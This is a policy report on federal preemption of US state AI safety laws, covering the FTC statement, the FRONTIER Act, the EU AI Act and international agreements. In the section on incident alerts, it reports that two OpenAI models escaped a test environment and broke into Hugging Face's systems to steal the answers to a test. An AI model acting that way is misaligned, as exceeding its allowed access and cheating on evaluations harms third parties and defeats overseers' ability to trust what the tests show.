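In its proposed policy statement, the FTC tries to use the FTC Act's ban on deceptive business practices to limit state law. The agency would pursue companies that steer their AI's outputs toward undisclosed objectives (Arnold & Porter, 2026). In its July announcement, the FTC (2026) cited Colorado's act as a law that appeared to coerce companies into altering outputs, and argued that federal law impliedly preempts such a law where the two conflict.

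Suppose a bank buys a model expecting the most accurate estimates of who will repay a loan. A state requires the developer to adjust the estimates so that approval rates for two groups are closer, and the developer does not tell the bank. The FTC would call this deceptive. On its theory, the developer cannot obey both state and federal law, so federal law overrides the state law.

But the developer could tell the bank about the adjustment. In a summary reposted as Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC accepts that a company may avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims. If so, most companies could comply with both laws, and there would be no conflict unless the state also banned the disclosure.

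A federal agency can preempt state law by making a binding rule within the powers Congress gave it. In 1982, for example, the Supreme Court held that a federal regulation on mortgages overrode California law. EPIC, the civil-liberties group, replied in its comments that "the FTC does not have the authority to preempt state law", as Broadband Breakfast reports, but that is too broad if taken literally. A policy statement, however, is not a binding rule. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court gave no deference to the Food and Drug Administration's stated view that its approval of drug labels preempted patients' lawsuits.

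Even a binding FTC rule might not override state AI laws. In 1990, a federal appeals court struck down an FTC rule that overrode state restrictions on optometry businesses. It held that the FTC has power over persons and companies, and that a state passing a law is neither. The agency could answer that it now plans to act only against companies and let courts decide whether state laws conflict with federal law. The statement itself would then preempt nothing, as the law firm Steptoe also concludes. In a joint comment with two other groups, the digital-rights group EFF (2026) also objects on free speech grounds to the FTC judging which AI outputs are accurate enough.

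The FTC stopped taking comments on the proposed statement on 31 July, and it was still only a proposal on 29 November. Sequeira (2026) notes in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the statement's main example, Colorado's repealed act, was out of date from the start. The proposal could still influence companies, since a developer that fears an FTC investigation may do only the minimum to comply with a state fairness law.

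### Has the pressure worked anyway?

A threat can change what legislators do even if a court would eventually reject it. MultiState reports that the threat to broadband money led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills in 2026, and that the White House also put political pressure on Republicans in Florida and Utah. The threat may be why Virginia decided to study independent verification instead of licensing it, though legislators may have had other reasons. Commerce's delay in publishing its list might even have helped the threat at first, because legislators in any state could worry that their state was on it, and no state could sue over an unpublished list.

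The effect across the country looks small. State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. They enacted somewhat fewer laws in the first half of the year, perhaps partly because of federal pressure, though governors' vetoes and differences in legislative calendars could also explain the drop. The states that matter most for frontier safety kept legislating. New York signed its law in the same month as the order, and Illinois followed in July. The pressure probably worked best on states that were undecided and badly wanted the broadband money.

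### The GUARDRAILS Act

Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii and other Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, a bill to cancel the order, in March 2026. The office of Senator Chris Murphy, a co-sponsor, said the bill would stop the government from withholding federal funds from states that enact AI safeguards. Schatz argued that Congress has a responsibility to get AI policy right, but that states "must not be penalized for acting in the public interest in the meantime". Five House Democrats, including Matsui, introduced a matching bill.

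The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January. Trump would almost certainly veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Opponents of the order might do better to bar the Commerce Department, through a provision in a spending bill, from using its budget to enforce the broadband condition, since a president is less likely to veto a whole spending bill over one provision.

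Canceling the order would remove the instruction to withhold broadband money. But the Justice Department could still join lawsuits against state AI laws, and the FTC could still finish its statement, because neither needs an executive order to use its existing powers.

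## What would Congress take from the states, and what would it give in return?

Unlike the president, Congress can override state AI laws outright. Since 2025, the White House and members of both parties have proposed several ways to do this. The proposals differ in how much state law they would override and which federal duties would replace it. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | State law it would displace | Federal duties on frontier developers | Status in early December 2026 |
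|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Almost all regulation of AI | None | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Rules on AI development and some rules on use | Apparently none like the state laws' | Recommendation |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating the development of models, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits for three years, plus whistleblower protections | Draft, which a narrower bill replaced |
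| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 | Duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date | Frameworks, incident reports, audits and emergency orders | House bill under revision |
| Representative Trahan's revision, 19 November 2026 | The same duties, but only where state law is less protective | No final text yet | Summary |
| SAFE AI Act, 19 November 2026 | No operative clause yet | No operative clause yet | Outline |

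### Bans without a replacement

The House passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. The House version barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. It exempted laws that treat AI like any other technology and laws that make AI easier to deploy.

Senate rules limit budget bills to fiscal matters, so senators turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for matters such as child safety, but a state law that unduly burdened AI would have lost its exception. Blackburn withdrew her support and proposed striking the whole provision. The Senate agreed on 1 July 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no.

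The 99–1 vote overstates the opposition to preemption. Once the provision was certain to lose, its supporters had no reason to defend it, and even Cruz voted to strike it. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) reports that House Republican leaders were considering preemption again in November 2025, this time in a defense bill. The final bill did not include it.

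The White House framework of March 2026 was more selective. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* quotes the framework's argument that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. The framework would also bar states from unduly burdening lawful uses of AI or penalizing developers when other people break the law with their models. States could still enforce general child-protection laws.

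### The June draft

The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, offered much more in exchange. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow safety frameworks, and hire licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) to judge whether those frameworks were adequate. The draft would also authorize $100 million a year through 2029, nearly seven times the 2026 funding, for CAISI, the federal center that tests models.

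State attorneys general could see companies' confidential reports and enforce the federal rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) compares this arrangement to the Clean Air Act and argues that having several enforcers means the federal government "isn't a single point of failure".

The preemption clause would expire after three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that the framework and audit duties would expire after three years too. State laws that had not been repealed could then take effect again, so companies would have a reason to support renewal.

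The draft also offered the most on access to AI. It would have:

- made the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource permanent and opened it to small companies
- funded AI research and teaching at institutions outside the top 100 recipients of federal research money
- created up to eight AI centers at community colleges and technical schools
- paid for research on AI teaching tools, with an emphasis on poor, rural and tribal students.

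The FRONTIER Act contains none of this, because its sponsors carried over only the parts of the draft that concern the Commerce Department. States would still give up some authority over safety but would get no help with access in return.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it. The financial tests cover a company and its affiliates over the previous three years.

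| Tier | Test | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, register, and report regularly on risks from internal use |
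| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed IVO to assess whether its precautions are adequate |

The spending test would cover rich start-ups that the state laws mostly miss. A company that spent $2 billion on AI over three years but earned $30 million a year would count as large under the federal bill, but not under California's SB 53. However, the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the department could not extend the rules to cover it.

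The bill would fix two weaknesses in the state laws. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could not comply by promising almost nothing. The theft of model weights would also count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody had been hurt. Alder, the invented company that discovered such a theft at 9 a.m. on Monday, 6 March 2028, would have to report it by 9 a.m. that Thursday.

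Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a 100-day violation could cost $100 million. Unlike the state laws' penalties, these would also apply to small frontier developers.

The yearly audit closely follows Illinois's and checks whether a company kept its promises. The IVO would have the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's precautions are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss would be $10 billion, so the model would pass. A regulator that set a limit on the probability of catastrophe might refuse it.

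A company could also release a model that failed this test. The bill penalizes a very large developer for not hiring an IVO, denying the IVO access or failing to respond to its report, but not directly for rejecting its advice. The department's regulations might require corrective action in some cases. Otherwise, only an emergency order could stop the release.

The IVO duty might also start late. It begins a year after the department licenses the first IVO with room for a client, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no independent private market for this work exists yet. The group, which campaigns for AI safety rules, wants the government to do the work until such a market develops.

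### Emergency orders

Under the bill, the secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses a present or impending catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The secretary would first have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger was too imminent to do so. The company could request a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request.

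A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, though the secretary could renew it by making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

If this process had existed in June 2026, the government would have had to tell Anthropic what danger it saw in Fable 5. Anthropic might still have had to keep the model offline for 19 days, because courts could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds.

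The bill would also stop every federal official, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could still try to use export controls by giving a different reason.

### What section 9 would take

Under Section 9, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing how they manage catastrophic risk, having outsiders assess it, and reporting incidents to the government. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law this provision targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, set terms for their own purchases and enforce general laws.

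The word "new" could lead to a lawsuit. If it covers only obligations that states create after the bill becomes law, the three frontier laws would survive. But the bill would bar states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and this and the sponsors' summary suggest that Congress would mean to displace existing duties too.

Section 9 would also take effect before most of the federal duties. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, states would immediately lose the power to enforce the corresponding duties in their own laws. The Commerce Department would have until 28 August to set up a system for incident reports, and large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish their frameworks. Congress could close this gap by letting each state duty stand until its federal replacement takes effect.

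The June draft's preemption clause was broader but temporary, while section 9 has no end date. Section 9 would displace the modest laws that states have passed, but it might not displace much stronger ones. A state could argue that a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one in SB 1047, falls outside section 9 because it is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. A court might still find that such a ban obstructed the balance Congress chose between risks and benefits.

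State attorneys general could sue to enforce the federal rules on frameworks, audits and reports. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, any state case would have to wait, and a lenient federal settlement could end it.

The bill would also limit state law in provisions outside section 9. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. They could still sue the developer under general state law.

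### Five state laws under three clauses

The table covers the House version of the moratorium, the June draft and the July version of the FRONTIER Act. SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots, requires companies to have a protocol for users who mention suicide. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they refer users to crisis services.

| State law | Moratorium | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
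|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: frameworks and incident reports | Falls | Probably falls | Falls, except probably its whistleblower protections |
| Illinois's SB 315: yearly audits | Falls | Probably falls | Falls |
| California's AB 2013: summaries of training data | Falls | Falls, according to Trahan's office | Probably survives |
| Colorado's SB 26-189: automated decisions | Falls | **Doubtful** for developers' duties; deployers' duties survive | Survives |
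| California's SB 243: companion chatbots | Falls | Probably survives | Mostly survives; **doubtful** for the yearly report |

Trahan's office told Roll Call that the June draft would preempt AB 2013, although that law only requires developers to describe their training data. Colorado also requires developers to describe their training data to the companies that use their tools, so the draft could preempt that requirement too.

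The doubt about SB 243 arises because section 9 bars states from requiring reports of safety incidents involving any AI model, not just frontier models. A company that built its own chatbot could argue that each crisis referral is such an incident. California could reply that it is regulating the chatbot service, and that its law is partly meant to protect minors.

### When a sales ban regulates development

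The June draft would preempt laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. A state might try to avoid preemption by regulating sales instead. California tried something similar with meat and lost at the Supreme Court in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012).

Federal law bars states from adding to federal rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California had required slaughterhouses to kill pigs and other animals that could not walk, and banned the sale of meat from those animals. The state argued that the sales ban, at least, did not regulate slaughterhouses. The justices unanimously rejected this argument, because the ban's purpose was to make slaughterhouses handle the animals as California wanted. If states could do this, they could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in other ways.

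A law against selling models trained on dangerous virus papers could fail for the same reason, since it would control training through sales. So even if a state worded its law as a sales ban to satisfy the dormant Commerce Clause, the law could still be preempted. A law that barred hospitals from using hiring software unless its developer had tested it for bias could be preempted too. In 2004, the Supreme Court held that federal law could preempt a rule on which vehicles fleet owners may buy, even though the rule did not directly bind carmakers.

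States would have good replies. The June draft protects laws on use and deployment, and the word "specifically" narrows its reach. In *Harris*, the Court also distinguished a complete ban on slaughtering horses for food, because such a ban determines which animals reach a slaughterhouse rather than how the slaughterhouse operates. By analogy, a ban on companion chatbots for children would be safer from preemption than a ban on chatbots trained in a particular way.

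Congress must also write preemption clauses that regulate companies rather than give orders to state legislatures. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting, because it dictated what laws legislatures could pass. The Court said that a valid preemption clause must rest on a power the Constitution grants Congress and be best read as regulating private actors. A clause that begins "no State may" can still meet this test if it in effect gives companies a right to operate under federal rules alone, as the Airline Deregulation Act does for airlines. The FRONTIER Act would probably meet the test because it sets federal rules for the same companies it shields from state rules. The 2025 moratorium was more vulnerable because it set no federal rules, though its defenders could have argued that it gave developers a federal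 right to be free of state rules.

### Turning the ceiling into a floor

The July version of section 9 sets a ceiling on state law for the subjects it covers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan released a summary on 19 November 2026 that changes this to "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws survive.

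The July bill would set a federal deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. A state could still enforce a 24-hour deadline if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. In either case, the federal deadline would override California's 15-day deadline.

The full text had not been published by 29 November, so it is less clear who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". If the text doesn't specify who decides, judges will, perhaps when a company refuses to pay a state penalty. That could take years, and courts in different parts of the country might disagree.

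Congress could instead let the Commerce Department decide, when a state or company asks, whether a state AI law is more protective than the federal one. A federal agency can already make a similar decision about state consumer protections for electronic payments. Letting the department decide would be faster, but an administration that disliked state AI laws could use the power to get rid of them. As a compromise, Congress could presume that a state law is more protective and let the department object only with published reasons that a court can review.

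Whoever decides which state rules survive will also need to know whether to compare individual provisions or whole laws. California's SB 53 is weaker than the July bill on stolen weights but stronger on whistleblowers. If provisions are compared one by one, California would keep its whistleblower rules and lose its incident rules, but if whole laws are compared, it would keep or lose all of SB 53.

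Some state rules could increase one danger while reducing another. For example, if a state required developers to give its auditors a copy of their model weights, the auditors could test the models more thoroughly, but thieves would have another place to steal the weights from. A good definition should therefore depend on whether the rule reduces catastrophic risk overall, not just on whether it demands more of companies.

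A federal floor would give companies less than they want, because they would still have to follow stricter rules in any state that added them. But it could slow the growth of a patchwork of state laws if state legislators decided that the federal minimum was good enough.

### Who wants which bargain

*Technology companies* mostly want a ceiling. CCIA, the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, arguing that it could fragment regulation, but he signed it. With only a floor, states could still pass such bills, and CCIA would have to fight them one at a time.

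*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a different route that OpenAI proposed in June. Under this "reverse federalism", Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Developers would give up little by supporting this because they already have to comply with much of it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also sees state laws as a possible blueprint, but finds that the ones that passed were mostly modest and close to existing industry practice. Copying them would therefore make current practice uniform but not much safer.

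Anthropic has taken two rather different positions. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stricter legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that Trump's adviser David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed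 to restrain.

Safety and consumer groups opposed the June draft more than the July bill. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* objected that the draft would leave oversight largely to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. In a LawAI article, Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping.

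The sponsors then spent seven weeks revising it. AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption and stronger audits in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces. But Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill lets members of the public report incidents confidentially, but it does not protect employees from retaliation if they do so.

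In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups asked the Senate for a federal floor, binding safety standards written by the government, and mandatory independent audits. They argued that Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Trahan's November revision would meet the request for a federal floor.

*State officials* of both parties have defended their authority. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general wrote to Congress against the moratorium, arguing that it would wipe out reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms. In June, 260 legislators from all 50 states made a similar appeal, arguing that states need to be able to respond to new problems while Congress debates. Both groups mainly opposed a ban with no replacement, so this does not show that all of them would reject a strong federal law. But a floor would take much less power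 from them than a ceiling, and state attorneys general would probably welcome the right to enforce federal rules as well as their own.

### Polls

Polls show that Americans want AI rules, but their answers about who should write them depend on the question. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of respondents preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible, even if that means fewer rules. Gallup did not ask in that question whether the rules should come from Congress or the states.

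In November 2025, the Institute for Family Studies and the pollster YouGov asked voters about the proposal to block state AI laws through the defense bill. About three times as many opposed it as supported it. The institute later joined the groups asking for a federal floor. Voters would probably answer a question about losing state protections differently from one about replacing 50 sets of rules with a single strong standard, so the poll is better evidence of opposition to a moratorium than to a bill like the FRONTIER Act.

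### What can pass

The FRONTIER Act began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). One of them, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill was still under revision at the end of November.

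Other efforts were at an earlier stage:

- Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill in September (LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).
- The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her own framework for catastrophic risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).
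- Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's revision (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse. Democrats will then control the House, which makes a pure moratorium very unlikely and a floor more likely. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto a bill that let states go further than his "minimally burdensome" standard. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption will need support from both parties.

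One possible deal would bar states from adding their own rules only on subjects where a federal duty is already in force, giving companies a single standard on those subjects. States could regulate them again if Congress stopped funding the agency responsible. Meanwhile, New York's frontier law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress begins.

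## Which questions need international agreement, and what room does that leave the states?

Even a strong federal law would not bind most developers outside the United States. This hardly matters for regulating hiring software, which mostly affects people near the employer, but it matters a great deal for slowing frontier development if it becomes too dangerous, keeping dangerous model weights from spreading, warning other countries about incidents, and getting computing power to poorer countries.

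### How companies and rival countries escape national rules

Suppose Congress made developers wait 90 days, the longest wait Dario Amodei suggested, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A Chinese developer three months behind could catch up during the wait. An American company might also move the work to a foreign subsidiary, unless the law applied abroad. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that experts think no company can credibly slow down alone. Some favor a deal like those on nuclear weapons, in which each side accepts limits and can check on the other.

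Inspectors would probably start by looking for large data centers. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could train a model at the 10^26 threshold in about a month, but it would draw about 200 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A country that cheated with 5,000 chips would need only 10 megawatts, but the training would take 19 months. Inspections would therefore catch fast violations more easily than slow ones, and better training methods would keep reducing the number of chips a violator would need.

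A national ban on releasing dangerous weights fails once a developer abroad publishes an equivalent. Limits on American models can also push customers toward foreign ones. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office, senators argued that the administration's unpredictable restrictions gave buyers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models.

An agreement on weights would also have to define which ones are dangerous, because many people and companies want most open models to stay available. Leading American AI companies said in July that they wanted to keep access to Chinese models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*).

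Incident alerts fail when those who know about a problem have no duty to tell those it affects. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own testing. If the victim had been a bank in Barbados, none of the three state frontier laws would have required OpenAI to tell the Barbadian government. Governments may also keep quiet, since an alert can reveal a weakness or embarrass a national champion.

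An effort to widen access to AI can fail even if no country breaks a rule, because each rich country can leave the expense to the others. A poor country cannot get chips by passing a law, and it has little power to set terms with the companies that sell AI. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants governments to be able to cut off a frontier model in an emergency, and thinks this should be a condition of the sale. But Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company could decline to sell there.

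### Promises, and one treaty that is not in force

| Agreement or appeal | Status in early December 2026 | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention, opened for signature in September 2024 | Treaty, apparently not in force | China has not signed, and the United States has signed but not ratified |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July 2026 | Letter from AI company employees | Governments, and any commitment by the companies to slow down |
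| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Voluntary declaration | The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signers |
| UN Secretary-General's call for a framework, 23 November 2026 | Request to governments | Every government, since there is no agreed text to join |

Of these, only the convention could legally bind governments. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries, is separate from the European Union (EU). Its convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three from its own members. Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed no other ratification in late October. Even if four countries ratified in December, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027 because of its waiting period.

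The Council of Europe's AI convention, which protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, would do little about frontier models. It excludes national defense and lets governments exempt work that protects national security (Council of Europe, 2024). It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. A company training a dangerous model in secret would mostly fall outside it. China took no part in drafting the convention, so it can join only after the convention takes effect, by invitation and with the unanimous consent of the parties.

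American states would keep most of their freedom if the United States ratified the convention. The convention lets governments give people more protection than it requires. Its federal clause also lets a country like the United States accept the obligations in a way that fits its division of powers. Where a matter belonged to the states and the Constitution did not oblige them to legislate, the federal government would have to recommend the relevant provisions to them and encourage them to act.

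The Paris Call deals with frontier models more directly. Six governments and ten companies signed on the first day, according to the Canadian prime minister's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by the time the Dutch government published its list. Two weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, but his government did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

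Developers who signed promised to be able to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. That promise covers internal models, which the American state laws barely address, but not weights that other people have already downloaded. The other promises are looser. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signers agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incident alerts. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

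Macron has suggested making agreement to its principles a condition of market access. If the EU wrote that into law, a company could avoid the principles only by giving up European customers.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a broader framework, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules and independent evaluation of advanced models. He asked governments to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The UN General Assembly generally cannot bind its members, the Security Council can do so only if neither of those countries vetoes the decision, and a treaty would bind only the countries that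 joined it.

On pacing, Guterres warned in September that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unevenly applied and impossible to verify, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

"Pacing the Frontier" asks the US government to help with verification by supporting an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not yet ask anyone to slow down. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI endorsed the aim in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. But the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

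### Computing power for poorer countries

Poorer countries have had little say in any of this. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in a discussion on AI before (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, and participants at the Barbados summit suggested that neighboring countries share pools of GPUs.

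A shared pool need not be enormous. Utah's 264-GPU supercomputer costs $50 million over five years. If the 15 member states of the Caribbean Community split the cost of a similar one equally, each would pay about $670,000 a year. That would be much harder for Haiti to afford than for Barbados, so a fair scheme would need outside donors or shares based on income. Electricity and staff might also cost more than in Utah.

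Part of the benefit would be safety. According to a UN scientific panel, AI models perform worse in many African languages and Caribbean creoles and can be less safe in them. Local researchers with computing power could find those failures, which an American company may have little commercial reason to look for.

An American state could offer foreign universities time on its own computing cluster without a treaty. It would first have to persuade its taxpayers and any local researchers still waiting to use the cluster.

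### How the European Union divides the work

The EU's AI Act is the most developed example of binding AI law across several countries. It applies in all 27 member states and roughly separates the enforcement of rules on models from the enforcement of rules on their uses.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models. All of them must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models' weights. The act presumes a model is among the most powerful if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and restrict its sale. It can fine a developer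 up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $3 billion in revenue, like the fictional Alder, 3% would be $90 million, or 90 times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

National authorities enforce most of the rules on how AI is used. They enforce bans on practices such as social scoring, and will supervise "high-risk" systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and education. If a Dublin bank used a recruitment tool that another firm had built on Alder's model, Irish authorities would supervise the tool and the AI Office would supervise the model. The AI Office has a larger role when the same company builds both the model and the tool.

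In 2026, the EU postponed much of the national part. Duties for most high-risk systems, originally due to apply from August 2026, will now start on 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose AI, including frontier developers, still began on 2 August 2026. Rejected job applicants in the EU will get most of the act's protections eleven months after applicants in Colorado get those of that state's law.

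Supporters and opponents of preemption can both learn from the EU AI Act. eucrim's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* describes the act's rules as generally fully harmonized, so member states mostly cannot add stricter ones on the same matters. Americans would call this a ceiling. But the EU combined it with detailed duties and a regulator for frontier models, while the 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without providing either.

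### The European code and SB 53

The act's duties on systemic risk are broad, so the Commission arranged for independent experts to write a code of practice. A developer can sign the code to show that it complies, or prove compliance another way. When the code appeared in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The comparison below is with the safety and security chapter.

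| Duty | SB 53 | European code |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights that has hurt nobody | No report | Report to the AI Office within five days |
| Outside testing | Describe how the company uses outside assessors | Use independent evaluators, with exceptions for similarly safe models and when no qualified evaluator is available |
| Going ahead with a model | Describe thresholds and follow the company's own framework | Go ahead only if the company judges the systemic risks acceptable under criteria it has set in advance |
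| Publication | Publish the framework, with redactions | Give the framework to the AI Office, and publish a summary only where needed to assess or reduce risk |

Alder discovered the theft on 6 March 2028. If it had signed the European code and offered its model in Europe, it would have had to report the theft to the AI Office by 11 March, before anyone was hurt. California could get the same warning at almost no cost by asking for a copy of the report.

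SB 53 informs the public better than the European code does. A Californian can read a large developer's framework and see whether it has weakened, but a European may have only a summary, or nothing. The code relies more on the AI Office having enough skilled staff to question what companies send it.

### What American states may do abroad

The Constitution bars states from making treaties, and its Compact Clause requires them to get Congress's consent for any "Agreement or Compact" with another state or a foreign power. In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), the Supreme Court reasoned that states need consent only for agreements that increase their political power at the federal government's expense, although the clause read literally would cover almost any signed document.

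States therefore sign many modest agreements with foreign governments. In November 2023, Florida and Britain signed a nonbinding memorandum on trade. It listed AI among the industries in which they hoped to do more business, but did nothing for AI safety. The memorandum gave neither side any power over the other's companies, so it almost certainly did not need Congress's consent.

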